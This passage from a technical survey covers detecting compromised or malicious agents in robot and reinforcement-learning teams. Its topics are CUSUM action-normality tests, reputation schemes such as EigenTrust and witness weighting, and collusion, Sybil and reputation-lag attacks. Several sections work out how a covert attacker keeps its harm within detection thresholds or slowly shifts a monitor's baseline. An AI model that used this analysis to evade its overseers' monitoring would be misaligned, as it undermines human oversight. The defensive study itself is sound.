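$$z_t = -\tfrac12\,(y_1^2 + \dots + y_d^2).$$

Each squared variable has mean 1 and variance 2, so $z_t$ has mean $-d/2$ and variance $\tfrac14 \times 2d = d/2$. The 2023 score has no fixed mean for an honest robot. In the earlier example, the robot averages −0.45 at the junction and −0.02 in the open hall.

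### A cumulative sum in both directions

Because the honest mean is constant, detecting an attack becomes a matter of detecting a shift in a mean, which is what CUSUM does. Robot 1 subtracts the mean $m = -d/2$ from each score, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{d/2}$, and keeps two running sums:

$$c^+ \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\; c^+ + \frac{z_t-m}{\sigma} - \epsilon\right), \qquad c^- \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\; c^- + \frac{m-z_t}{\sigma} - \epsilon\right).$$

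The allowance $\epsilon$ stops ordinary noise from building up. Robot 1 flags robot 5 if either sum exceeds its threshold. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and thresholds of 10, the wheel speeds that scored −10 add 8.5 to $c^-$, so robot 1 flags robot 5 after two such steps in a row.

The upper sum, $c^+$, detects a peer that is too predictable. If robot 5 always drives at exactly the predicted speeds, it scores 0 and adds 0.5 to $c^+$ at each step, so robot 1 flags it after 21 steps. The 2023 detector would give a perfect score to a robot that always took the most likely action.

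CUSUM is optimal when the scores are independent, which they aren't here, so the justification for using it in this detector is experimental. When Kazari and colleagues replaced it with a window average, the AUC against random actions fell from 0.995 to 0.68 for a team of walking robots, but the AUC against attackers trained to minimise the reward stayed at 0.97 or above in all four tasks. Detection also depends on the allowance, $\epsilon$. For the walking robots, the AUC against random actions was 0.85 with $\epsilon = 0$, 0.99 with 0.5 and 0.55 with 1, and a team without examples of the attack would have no obvious way to find the best value. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions in reinforcement learning, adds that CUSUM suits lasting changes and may miss brief ones.

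Related work offers stronger guarantees in other settings. Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán (2025), in *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria*, prove that a form of CUSUM is asymptotically optimal in games where players coordinate through a public signal that an adversary may corrupt. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* uses a test based on betting. The observer starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that play will depart from the benchmark. If play fits the benchmark, the bets don't gain money on average, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%.

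When five robots all watch one another, they run 20 detectors, each of which can raise a false alarm. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) runs a CUSUM test for each of several harmful patterns, such as collusion, and divides a total alert budget of 5% among the tests. Dividing that budget equally among the robots' 20 detectors would give each one 0.25%.

### Results with continuous actions

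Kazari and colleagues tested the 2025 detector on four simulated tasks. In Multiwalker, five two-legged robots carry a package. In Tag, three predators chase a prey, and in World Comm, four agents chase one that can hide in forests. In Pistonball, ten pistons in a row move a ball. The action attack was the same as in 2023. The random attack chose any action with equal probability, and the gradient attack slightly changed each of the victim's normal actions in the direction that most reduced its estimated value. For comparison, the last column gives the AUC of the 2023 detector with each action dimension divided into levels.

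| Task (reward without attack) | Attack | Team reward | AUC, Gaussian | AUC, discrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker (−12.7) | Action | −107.6 | 0.996 | 0.972 |
| | Random | −75.6 | 0.995 | 0.855 |
| | Gradient | −42.7 | 0.674 | 0.566 |
| Tag (101.8) | Action | 64.9 | 0.993 | 0.948 |
| | Random | 68.1 | 0.843 | 0.893 |
| | Gradient | 90.4 | 0.653 | 0.858 |
| World Comm (37.6) | Action | 26.7 | 0.995 | 0.821 |
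| | Random | 30.4 | 0.677 | 0.713 |
| | Gradient | 34.7 | 0.884 | 0.913 |
| Pistonball (228.6) | Action | 83.1 | 0.999 | 0.758 |
| | Random | 202.1 | 0.997 | 0.970 |
| | Gradient | 215.1 | 0.581 | 0.554 |

The Gaussian detector did better than the discrete one in eight of the twelve cases, including every action attack. The discrete detector did better against the random and gradient attacks in Tag and World Comm. For the gradient attack, Kazari and colleagues suggest that a small change can push an action into a different level, which the discrete detector treats as a different action.

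They conclude that only attacks with little impact can escape detection. The table supports this for Pistonball, but less well elsewhere. In World Comm, random actions lowered the team's score by 7.2 points, two thirds of the drop caused by the action attack, and the AUC was only 0.677. In Multiwalker, the gradient attack lowered the score by 30 points, with an AUC of 0.674.

The detector flagged action attacks within five steps on average, with a very low false-alarm rate. This average excludes missed attacks, whereas the detection times from 2023 include them, treated as lasting until the end of the episode.

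When the predictor treated the action's dimensions as independent, the AUC against random actions in Tag fell from 0.84 to 0.53, so most of the evidence was in how the dimensions combined. Watching actions worked much better than watching for unusual observations, which gave AUCs between 0.5 and 0.61 against the three attacks in Multiwalker and Tag and couldn't identify the victim. Sharing one predictor per peer among all its observers worked about as well as giving each observer its own. In a team of ten where everyone watches everyone, sharing reduces the number of networks from 90 to 10.

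When two agents were attacked, Kazari and colleagues counted the attack as detected only if the detector flagged both. In Multiwalker, the AUC was 0.998 for action attacks and 0.997 for random attacks. In Pistonball, it was 0.997 and 0.983, respectively. Each predictor monitors one peer, so a second victim makes little difference as long as neither victim reports honest peers as malicious.

### Several kinds of normal behaviour

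A Gaussian has a single peak, but honest behaviour may have several. Suppose honest robots pass a fallen beam by steering 20° to the left or 20° to the right, equally often. The best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of 0° and a standard deviation of about 20°. Each honest action then scores about −0.5, while driving straight into the beam scores 0, the highest possible score.

Kazari and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption by comparing the average honest score with $-d/2$. The two were close in all four tasks. In Multiwalker, for example, the average was −2.010 and $-d/2$ was −2. But this check can't show that the distribution is Gaussian, because the average is $-d/2$ for any distribution whose mean and covariance the network predicts correctly, including the one at the beam. The variance of the honest score is a better test, because it should be 0.5 for a one-dimensional Gaussian and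 would be close to 0 at the beam.

Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel (2025), in *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems*, used a more flexible model, a normalizing flow. This neural network transforms a simple probability distribution into a more complicated one, which can have several peaks and whose density can still be calculated at each point. They trained it on 350 simulated missions in which robots spread out to monitor an area. In the tests, one robot tried to gain sole control of a particular spot. Depending on the test, it drove straight there, behaved normally at first and then crept towards it, favoured it slightly in every movement, or reported false positions until it had arrived.

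Wenger and colleagues compared three ways of deciding when to flag a robot:

- **One unlikely movement.** This caught attackers but raised too many false alarms, which accumulated over the many movements of a mission.
- **Too many unlikely movements.** This raised fewer false alarms but missed the robot that reported false positions. Its peers saw only one strange movement, the apparent jump when it began to report its true position.
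- **A low average log density.** This worked best, since one extremely unlikely jump can lower the whole average. It flagged at least 80% of each type of attacker and fewer than 5% of honest robots.

The test data had more than 50 honest robots for each attacker. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate, about three in four flagged robots would be honest. In 206 runs with real robots, detection was slightly less sensitive. The test area was small, so the jump to the true position was sometimes too short to show up in the average.

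### Turning normality into reputation

After a detector exposes an attacker, the attacker's average can recover too easily. In one of Wenger and colleagues' runs, an attacker's average fell below the threshold at the start, but the attacker then made enough normal movements to raise it above the threshold again. A reputation score can keep a record of the earlier drop.

One way to turn normality scores into a reputation score is to divide a mission into blocks of 20 steps and record a bad outcome for each block whose average normality score falls below a threshold. The blocks shouldn't overlap, or one strange action could count as several bad outcomes. If robot 1 sets the threshold so that 5% of honest blocks fail, the beta score with ageing settles at about 0.95 for an honest robot and about 0.40 for an attacked robot that fails 60% of its blocks.

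Robot 1 could also use Bayes' rule, but it couldn't use the normality score as the likelihood ratio, because the score compares the chosen action with the most likely honest action and doesn't account for what an attacker would do. If robot 1 assumes that attackers choose at random, going right at the junction multiplies the odds of malice by $(1/3)/0.1 = 3.3$, and going forward multiplies them by $(1/3)/0.7 = 0.48$.

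In both cases, the evidence shows that an action was unusual, not that it was harmful. An honest robot that detours around a hole in the floor would lose reputation if no training mission included such a hole. Robot 1 could reduce this problem by giving unusual actions more weight when the reward is also below the expected range.

Blocking a peer on this evidence can work well. When Wenger and colleagues' honest robots ignored a flagged robot's position, one of them moved in to watch the spot the flagged robot was trying to control. But Murimi had mixed results from cutting communication with flagged traffic lights. Doing so didn't meet the success criteria in every condition, and it did significant harm in one test with noisy sensors.

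### When honest behaviour changes

Predictors trained on fixed policies become outdated if the team keeps learning or gets a new task. Suppose robot 5 learns that the floor is firm and starts driving both wheels at about 0.7 m/s instead of 0.5, with the same variation as before. Its average score drops from −1 to about −3.1. The lower sum then rises by about 1.6 per step, and robot 1 flags robot 5 after about seven steps. An attacker that made robot 5 drive too fast would produce the same scores.

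Some changes are predictable, such as robots moving quickly at the start of a mission and slowly at the end. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accounts for these by comparing each score with the mean and standard deviation of normal scores at the same time step. This should work if missions follow a similar timetable, but not if robots reach the offices at a different time on every mission.

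The observer can account for lasting changes by updating its baseline gradually. *OpenEvoShield* (2026), a defence for teams of language models, adjusts the boundary of normal behaviour using a moving average that updates slowly. Slower updates make the baseline lag further behind current behaviour. If the baseline moves 1% of the way towards the latest behaviour at each step, and robot 5's speed rises by 0.001 m/s per step, the baseline ends up about 0.1 m/s behind the robot's actual speed.

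Updating the baseline faster also lets an undetected attacker's actions shift it faster. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) proposes a momentum term that limits how far each new batch of data can move the baseline. This slows the contamination but doesn't prevent it, and an attacker could change its behaviour slowly enough for the baseline to follow.

Comparing agents with their peers requires no stored baseline. Murimi's detector summarises how each traffic light moves between situations and actions, adds statistics from the lights' communication network, and looks for lights that stand out. If honest lights all adapt to new traffic in the same way, they should still resemble one another. On a grid of 100 lights, its average AUC was 0.905 against lights stuck on one signal, but only 0.571 against lights with inverted sensor readings.

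How the evidence is combined also matters. Murimi's simpler trust score, which averages a behaviour score and a communication score, had an AUC of 0.752 against inverted readings on a grid of 25 lights but 0.388 on the grid of 100. An AUC below 0.5 means that attacked lights tended to get higher trust scores than honest ones. Comparing agents with their peers also puts specialists at a disadvantage. The only robot with a thermal camera might stand out on every mission because its job is different.

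### Peers that are hard to observe

An observer can predict a peer's actions only if it knows something about what the peer is facing. Kazari and colleagues don't expect their 2023 detector to work when agents' observations have too little in common. Suppose robot 5 is in another wing and robot 1 receives only a list of its turns. Robot 1's best baseline may be that an honest robot turns left at 30% of junctions. An attacker that turns left 30% of the time, but at the wrong junctions, would look normal.

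A peer's reported movements are also weaker evidence than movements observed directly. Wenger and colleagues' robots learned each other's positions from messages, so the robot that reported false positions could hide almost its entire journey.

Even when actions are visible, few peers may be close enough to see them. In Pistonball, each piston observes only the pistons next to it, so a piston at the end of the row has a single observer. If an attacker controls both the end piston and its observer, no honest piston can see what the end piston does, and the rest of the team has only the attacker's report.

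## Combining reports from other agents

A robot that can't see a peer has to rely on reports from robots that can. If robot 1 searches the east wing while robots 2 and 5 search the west wing, robot 1 may know about robot 5 only from robot 2's reports. Reports also speed up learning, since three observers together gather as much evidence in ten rounds as one observer gathers in thirty.

With the beta score, robot 1 can add robot 2's counts of good and bad outcomes to its own, provided robot 2 observed those outcomes itself. In *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, Yu and Singh therefore let witnesses (agents that report on a peer) pass on only what they have observed directly. Otherwise robot 2 could tell robots 3 and 4 about one bad outcome, all three could report it, and robot 1 would count it three times.

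### False reports and false identities

Robot 1 has seen two good outcomes and three bad ones from robot 5, so robot 5's score is 0.43. If robot 4 is an accomplice and reports 20 good outcomes that never happened, the score rises to 0.85. False accusations can also lower an honest robot's score. Robot 3 is honest and has a score of 0.83 from nine good outcomes and one bad one, but 20 invented bad outcomes would lower it to 0.31. Colluding agents can praise one another while accusing everyone else.

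A single attacker can also hold several identities, known as a Sybil attack. If robot 1 takes the median of all the reports it receives and three are honest, an attacker that reports under four names controls the result. Physical robots have some protection, because four names whose radio signals all come from the same spot probably belong to one transmitter. Software agents have no similar protection unless somebody controls who can register.

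An attacker with a low score can return under a new name. A newcomer's beta score is 0.5, so a new name raises the attacker's score if the old one was below 0.5. According to Marcianò in *Accurate Colluding Agents Detection by Reputation Measures*, newcomers on eBay start at zero, the lowest possible score. This removes the gain from a new name, but honest newcomers also start with the lowest score.

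### EigenTrust

One defence against false reports is to give more weight to reports from agents with good reputations. But those reputations also depend on reports, which need weights of their own. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, solve this circular problem by recalculating the scores until they stop changing.

Each agent $j$ first subtracts its unsatisfactory dealings with each peer $i$ from its satisfactory ones, and replaces any negative result with zero. It then divides the results by their total, so that its trust in all its peers adds up to 1. If $c_{ji}$ is the share that $j$ gives to $i$, and $r_i$ is the reputation of $i$, one round of the calculation is

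$$r_i \leftarrow \sum_j c_{ji}\, r_j.$$

Suppose robot 1 has a balance of 8 with robot 2 and 2 with robot 5, so it gives them shares of 0.8 and 0.2. Robot 2 has a balance of 6 with robot 1 and 2 with robot 5, so its shares are 0.75 and 0.25. Robot 5 divides its trust equally between the other two. The calculation below starts from equal reputations.

| Round | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
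| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.417 | 0.433 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.192 |
| 3 | 0.402 | 0.416 | 0.182 |
| Limit | 0.402 | 0.414 | 0.184 |

In round 1, for example, robot 5 receives $0.2 \times 0.333$ from robot 1 and $0.25 \times 0.333$ from robot 2, a total of 0.15.

Dividing by the total prevents robot 5 from gaining influence by exaggerating, because balances of 5,000 and 5,000 give the same shares as 5 and 5. Its low reputation also limits the effect of its lies. If it falsely reports no trust in robot 1, robot 1's reputation falls only from 0.40 to 0.35.

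However, these scores are shares of a fixed total, not estimates of how often a peer behaves well. In a team of 100 the average score is 0.01, so a threshold chosen for a small team does not work in a large one. Replacing negative balances with zero also makes robot 1 treat a peer that has sabotaged it fifty times like one it has never met.

### Agents trusted in advance

Collusion can defeat this version. Suppose robot 4 joins the team, and robots 4 and 5 give all their trust to each other. In every round, robots 1 and 2 pass some of their reputation to robot 5 and get none back. If all four start with equal reputations, robots 1 and 2 together hold less than 4% of the total after ten rounds.

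EigenTrust therefore returns part of the total in every round to agents that the designer trusts in advance:

$$r_i \leftarrow \alpha \sum_j c_{ji}\, r_j + (1-\alpha)\, v_i.$$

Here $v_i$ is zero for every agent except those trusted in advance, and the $v_i$ add up to 1. If the designer picks robots 1 and 2 and sets $\alpha = 0.8$, the colluding pair gets 47% of the total reputation, and robot 5 scores as high as robot 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the pair's share falls to 18%. A smaller $\alpha$ gives more protection but makes the scores depend less on evidence and more on the designer's choice. If the designer picks robots 1 and 5 by mistake, the pair gets 59% even with $\alpha = 0.5$.

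If an attacker may take over any team member at any time, it is hard to see who could safely go on this list.

Marcianò adds that the method reduces the differences between honest agents. In an example with twelve agents, one peer assigns trust of 0.44 to a well-regarded agent and 0.01 to a less effective but honest one. The correction changes these to 0.188 and 0.102. The example uses an extreme value, $\alpha = 0.2$, and a larger value would reduce the differences less.

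### Several colluding groups

Marcianò looks for colluding pairs directly. Two agents count as colluding if they trust each other highly, their trust in each other is similar, and everyone else's trust in them is low. The last condition keeps good agents that rightly praise each other from being counted as colluding. But a ring of three could evade the test if robot 4 praised only robot 5, 5 praised only 6, and 6 praised only 4, since no two would praise each other.

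*Using Trust and Reputation for Detecting Groups of Colluded Agents* (Cotronei, Giuffrè and colleagues, 2024) argues that when colluders form separate groups, EigenTrust confuses malicious agents with honest ones that do poor work, because both have low reputations. The paper's method groups agents by how strongly and how equally they trust each other, then calculates each group's average reputation. It removes any group whose average is at or below a threshold and repeats the calculation without that group.

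Cotronei and colleagues illustrate this with eight agents, grouped into two honest pairs and two colluding pairs. The averages are 0.20 and 0.12 for the honest pairs and 0.12 and 0.06 for the colluding ones. With a threshold of 0.11, the method first removes only the pair at 0.06. Without that pair's praise, the other colluders' average drops to 0.10, so the method removes them too. But the result depends on a narrow choice of threshold. At 0.13, the first round would have removed an honest pair, and at 0.09 the second colluding pair would have stayed. They leave this choice to a human administrator and call it arbitrary.

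In a simulated network of 10,000 agents, a quarter of them malicious, 97% of the agents that the new method flagged were malicious, compared with 77% for the researchers' own earlier variant of EigenTrust. If both methods caught all 2,500 malicious agents, the new method wrongly flagged about 80 honest agents and the variant about 750. When malicious agents were rarer, the variant's figure fell as low as 15%, while the new method's stayed between 89% and 98%. The comparison doesn't include the original EigenTrust, so it is weak evidence of how many false alarms the original would raise. The new method also took 1,700 seconds instead of about 100, and it requires everyone's ratings in one place, which a team without a central supervisor may not have.

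### Weighting witnesses by their accuracy

Robot 1 can judge witnesses by their reports instead of their reputations. If robot 4 praises robot 5 and robot 1 then has a bad experience with robot 5, robot 1 has a reason to give less weight to robot 4's next report. This method doesn't require a list of agents trusted in advance.

In Yu and Singh's method, a witness reports three numbers that add up to 1: its belief that the peer is trustworthy, its belief that the peer is not, and the remaining uncertainty $u$. Robot 1 gives each witness a weight $w$, which starts at 1. It multiplies both beliefs by $w$ and adds the amount removed to $u$. It then combines the adjusted reports using Dempster's rule, a standard way of merging such beliefs from independent sources.

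After dealing with the peer itself, robot 1 gives it a rating $\rho$ between 0 and 1. It converts each witness's report into a probability $p$ that the peer is trustworthy, and updates the witness's weight:

$$p = \frac{b+u}{1+u}, \qquad w \leftarrow w\left(1 - \frac{|p-\rho|}{2}\right),$$

where $b$ is the belief that the peer is trustworthy. (The 2 comes from a setting that the designer can change.)

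Suppose robot 4 rates robot 5 as 0.8 trustworthy, 0.1 untrustworthy and 0.1 uncertain, so $p = 0.82$. Robot 1 then has a bad experience with robot 5 and rates it at 0.1, which lowers robot 4's weight from 1 to 0.64. If robot 4 repeats its report, robot 1 adjusts the values to 0.51, 0.06 and 0.42. Robot 1 therefore gives less and less weight to a discredited witness, but it never treats the witness's praise as evidence against a peer, whereas the RepNet rule described earlier would.

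Yu and Singh tested this with 100 simulated agents. Ten of them reported the opposite of their true ratings, ten exaggerated upwards and ten exaggerated downwards. The average error in predicting a peer's rating fell from 0.31 to about 0.17 after 5,000 rounds, and below 0.05 after 8,000. By round 5,000, the weight given to agents that reported the opposite of their ratings had dropped to about 0.2. Using six witnesses instead of one helped much less, reducing the error at round 5,000 only from 20% to 17%.

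The method needs robot 1 to deal with the peer itself at some point, because otherwise it has nothing to check the reports against. The simulated liars also lied consistently, whereas an accomplice could report truthfully on everyone except robot 5 and keep nearly full weight until it lied about robot 5. The formula can only lower a weight, so an honest witness whose reports differ from robot 1's experience by 0.05 on average would lose about 70% of its weight over 50 updates.

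### Trust over one-way links

Sometimes robot 1 can send messages to a peer but can't receive any from it, perhaps because the peer has a weaker transmitter. Robot 1 may still need to know whether it is safe to send its map to that peer. *Learning Trust Over Directed Graphs in Multiagent Systems* (Akgün, Gil and colleagues, 2022) gives a protocol for this case. A directed graph is a network in which each link has a direction.

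Every time agent $i$ receives a message from peer $j$, it also gets a noisy trust observation $\alpha_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, for example from the physical signal that carries the message. These observations must be independent and must average more than ½ for honest peers and less than ½ for malicious ones. In each round, every honest agent does the following:

1. For each peer it receives messages from, it adds $\alpha_{ij} - \tfrac12$ to a running total. Its opinion of the peer is 1 if the total is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.
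2. For every other peer $q$, it averages its own previous opinion with those of the neighbours it trusts:
$$o_{iq}(t) = \frac{1}{|N_i(t)|}\sum_{j \in N_i(t)} o_{jq}(t-1),$$
where $N_i(t)$ contains agent $i$ itself and the neighbours it currently trusts.
3. It trusts any peer about which its opinion is at least ½, and sends its list of opinions to its neighbours.

An honest agent keeps collecting observations of neighbours it distrusts, so it corrects mistaken early judgments. In the bandit scheme, by contrast, honest agents that blocked each other by accident stopped learning about each other.

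Akgün and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, every honest agent eventually classifies every other agent correctly and continues to do so. The theorem requires the honest agents to be strongly connected, meaning that information can travel from any of them to any other through honest agents alone. It also requires at least one honest agent to receive messages directly from each malicious agent. It does not limit the number of malicious agents.

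The proof has two stages. First, the noise in the running totals averages out, so after some finite time every honest agent judges all its direct neighbours correctly. From then on, malicious agents have no influence on honest opinions. Second, the correct opinions spread through the averages and gradually replace the errors malicious agents introduced earlier.

### A small network that works, and two that don't

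Robots 1, 2 and 3 are honest. Robot 1 sends messages to robot 2, robot 2 to robot 3, and robot 3 to robot 1. Robot 5 is malicious and sends messages only to robot 2. All opinions start at 1. Once robot 2 has seen enough to set its opinion of robot 5 to 0, the other opinions change as follows.

| Rounds later | Robot 2's opinion of robot 5 | Robot 3's opinion | Robot 1's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
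| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 |

Robot 3 stops trusting robot 5 after two rounds and robot 1 after four.

If the link from robot 2 to robot 3 is removed, the honest robots are no longer strongly connected. Robot 2 still identifies robot 5, but robot 3 receives no reports, so its opinion of robot 5 stays at 1. Robot 1 receives reports only from robot 3, so its opinion also stays at 1, and both robots trust robot 5 forever.

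The other failure can occur if that link is restored and a malicious robot 4 joins the team. Suppose robot 5 now sends messages only to robot 4, and robot 4 sends messages to robot 2. Robot 2 eventually recognises robot 4 as malicious and ignores it, but the honest robots have no evidence about robot 5, so their opinions of robot 5 stay at 1. Starting those opinions at 0 wouldn't solve this. If robot 2 listened to robot 4's praise of robot 5 for ten rounds before rejecting robot 4, the three honest robots would settle on an opinion of about 0.69. Akgün and colleagues ran a similar test with two honest and two malicious agents, and the honest ones misjudged the unobserved attacker in all ten trials.

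When both conditions held, their simulations worked well even with 40 honest agents against 60 malicious ones that always reported the opposite of the truth. Trust observations averaged 0.55 for honest agents and 0.45 for malicious ones. Every honest agent classified everyone correctly after 58 rounds on average in random networks, and after 113 when the honest agents formed a ring. The slowest of 1,000 trials took 175 rounds. The theoretical guarantee is far weaker, since at these averages it takes about 2,000 rounds to ensure a 99% probability that an agent has permanently settled on the correct classification of even one neighbour.

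The assumption about the observations matters more than the speed, because an attacker whose trust observations averaged more than ½ would pass as honest. Its neighbours would then permanently include its opinions in their averages.

### Learning which neighbours to listen to

Agents might also learn by trial and error whose messages to use. *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Fung, Hailes and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for this called RLTC. Each agent decides for itself which neighbours' messages to use, without combining opinions about peers.

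In their task, agents on a square grid have to agree on the value 1. Each reliable agent starts with 1 or, with some probability, 0. Unreliable agents always send 0. At every step, each reliable agent picks a value at random from its own and those of the neighbours it trusts. If everyone trusts everyone, a single unreliable agent will eventually turn the whole team to 0, and the team can't recover because there is no 1 left to copy.

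Under RLTC, each agent records whether it trusts each neighbour, and can change one of these settings per step. The agent learns which changes to make through Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each possible change given the current settings. The reward is 1 if the agent and all its neighbours hold the right value, and −1 otherwise. Training lasts 20,000 episodes of 30 steps.

Fung and colleagues measured success as the share of reliable agents holding the right value. They compared RLTC with agents that trusted everyone and with an "Oracle" version that knew from the start which neighbours were reliable. On a grid of 16 agents, RLTC had a significantly higher success rate than the agents that trusted everyone, and the rate rose with the share of reliable agents. The advantage remained when unreliable agents sent 0 or 1 at random. Performance was similar on grids of up to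 100 agents.

Copying from reliable agents neither adds nor removes errors on average, so if 30% of the starting values are wrong, the Oracle should succeed 70% of the time. RLTC can't do better on average, because its agents decide whom to trust without looking at anyone's value. But an agent that trusts nobody keeps its starting value, which is also right 70% of the time, so a high success rate doesn't show that the agents have worked out who is reliable.

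Fung and colleagues found that RLTC agents classified relatively few of their neighbours correctly, and often preferred their own values to those of reliable neighbours. Much of the improvement probably came from agents giving less weight to all their neighbours' values, including those of reliable neighbours.

RLTC would also be slow to detect a new attacker. The unreliable agents stayed in the same places throughout each run. Because an agent's choices depended only on its current trust settings, a trained agent would change those settings in the same way in every episode, even if an attacker had since taken over a different neighbour. Fung and colleagues suggest that agents could recommend trust scores to one another and consider past interactions, but leave both to future work.

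### Acting before the news arrives

Even truthful reports take time to travel. In *The Reputation Lag Attack*, Sirur and Muller study an attacker that exploits this delay by harming agents that haven't yet heard about its earlier behaviour. In their model, honest agents exchange news at random times. Whenever the attacker gets a chance to act, it can treat one agent well, treat one badly, or wait. Each agent's opinion of the attacker depends only on how many good and bad acts the agent has heard of, and the agent refuses to deal with the attacker when that opinion is too low.

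Suppose robots 1 to 4 each accept robot 5's help unless they know of more bad acts than good ones. Robot 5 does three good acts and waits until everyone has heard about them. If news travelled instantly, robot 5 could then do four bad acts before everyone refused its help. If the four robots then lose contact with each other, it can do four bad acts to each of them, or 16 in total. Even with no record, it can do one bad act to each robot, or four in total, compared with one if news were instant.

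Sirur and Muller prove that in the worst case for the team, the attacker always does its good acts first, then waits, then does its bad acts. In any plan where nobody refuses the attacker, moving a good act earlier gives news of it more time to spread, and moving a bad act later gives news of it less time, so neither change lowers any agent's opinion of the attacker.

The proof assumes that old acts count as much as new ones. Ageing breaks this assumption, because the good acts lose value while the attacker waits for the news to spread. With the factor of 0.95 used earlier, three good acts count for little more than a single new one after 20 rounds.

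Faster communication also helps the team once everyone knows about the attacker's good acts and the attacker has started doing harm. Sirur and Muller show that, from then on, more frequent contact between honest agents can never improve the attacker's chances. Before that point, more contact would also spread the attacker's good reputation faster.

It is unclear how serious the attack is in practice. In an earlier simulated marketplace by Kerr and Cohen, the attack was less successful than returning under a new identity. Sirur and Muller argue that the two attacks worked much the same way there, because buyers learned only after a delay that a seller had cheated them.

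They also prove that it is NP-hard for the attacker to determine whether it can get away with a given number of bad acts, even if it knows in advance exactly when the honest agents will communicate. No known method solves all large problems of this kind quickly. This offers little protection to a team of five robots on a short mission, because an attacker could check every plan. In a larger team, the attacker might still do plenty of harm with a plan that isn't the best possible.

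## How much harm fits inside the expected range

A covert attacker tries to lower the team's reward as far as possible while keeping its peers' test statistics within their limits. The harm it can do depends more on the test than on the attacker's skill, so a team can calculate in advance how much harm its own test would allow.

Robots 1 and 5 again work as a pair. When both are honest, their shared reward averages 10 per round with a standard deviation of 1.

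### One reward at a time

The earlier test checks each reward separately and accepts anything from 7 to 13. An attacker with precise control over the outcome could keep every reward just above 7, and the pair would lose almost 3 points per round without the test ever raising an alarm. If an attacker with less control lowers the mean by 0.5, rewards still fall outside the range in well under 1% of rounds. Because the test keeps no record of past rewards, it can't distinguish those rounds from an honest peer's bad luck. In both cases, the total harm grows in proportion to the length of the mission.

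*Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) compares a test of this kind with CUSUM, which keeps a running sum, for machines whose sensor readings an attacker can replace. Both tests use the squared distance between a reading and its predicted value, scaled so that it averages 1 for a single honest sensor. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the single-reading test accepts squared distances up to 6.6, so an attacker can keep a reading wrong by 2.6 standard deviations indefinitely. CUSUM subtracts an allowance $b$ from each squared distance before adding it to the sum. This allowance has to be slightly above 1 to stop honest noise from building up. In the long run, CUSUM accepts a constant squared distance of $b$, so the attacker can sustain an error of a little over one standard deviation, less than half of what the single-reading test allows.

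### Adding up the rewards

Robot 1 does much better if it averages all the rewards and knows the honest mean exactly. The sample-size formula from the discussion of rewards, solved for the shortfall, gives $d = 3.61\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ for 1% false alarms and 90% detection. The total harm at that point is

$$n\,d = 3.61\,\sigma\sqrt{n},$$

or about 36 points over 100 rounds and 361 over 10,000. A mission that lasts a hundred times as long allows only ten times as much harm, and the share of the reward that the attacker can take drops from 3.6% to 0.36%.

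The square root comes from the noise, because the total reward of an honest pair has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is 10 points over 100 rounds and 100 points over 10,000. Harm can be mistaken for bad luck only if it is not much larger than that. A more cautious attacker that accepts at most a 10% chance of detection can do about 10 points of harm over 100 rounds and 104 over 10,000. This limit is lower but still grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so a steady loss can't stay hidden from such a test forever.

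The same law holds for secret messages. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) studies a sender trying to use a noisy radio channel without a "warden" noticing. In $n$ uses of the channel, the sender can transmit on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ bits while the warden does hardly better than guessing. If it tries to send more, either the warden eventually notices with certainty or the receiver can't read the message reliably.

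### Harm before the alarm

The calculation above assumes that robot 1 starts averaging when the attack starts, which CUSUM doesn't require. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, analyse how much damage an attacker can do before CUSUM raises an alarm, if it knows the average time $A$ between false alarms. For a loss of $\mu$ per round and a standard deviation of 1, the alarm threshold $h$ satisfies

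$$A = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\big(\exp(h) - h - 1\big), \qquad \text{average delay} = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\big(\exp(-h) + h - 1\big).$$

With one false alarm per 10,000 rounds, these formulas give the following.

| Loss per round | Average rounds until the alarm | Total loss by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 61 |
| 0.033 | 2,330 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 5,640 | 56 |
| 0.001 | 9,370 | 9 |

CUSUM catches large losses quickly, and tiny losses add up to little, so the total harm is greatest for losses in between, at about $0.77\sqrt{A}$. Ramtin and colleagues prove that this maximum grows with the square root of $A$, so making false alarms a hundred times rarer raises the worst-case harm about tenfold.

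Alarms also become less informative as the loss gets smaller. When an attacker causes a loss of 0.01 per round, an alarm comes after 5,640 rounds on average, compared with 10,000 for an honest peer, so an alarm is weak evidence of malice. If the team dismisses it as false and resets the sum, the attacker can, on average, cause the same amount of harm again before the next alarm.

The formulas assume continuous observation and a CUSUM tuned to the exact size of the loss. A real team wouldn't know that size, so its results would be somewhat worse.

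### The cost of tolerance

So far robot 1 has known that the honest mean is exactly 10. If its baseline may be wrong by up to $e$, it has to lower its alarm threshold by $e$, or it will flag honest peers for its own mistake. The harm that fits under the threshold becomes

$$e\,n + 3.61\,\sigma\sqrt{n}.$$

The table compares the three tests, assuming that the true honest mean is 10 and that the attacker facing the single-reward test can precisely control the outcome.

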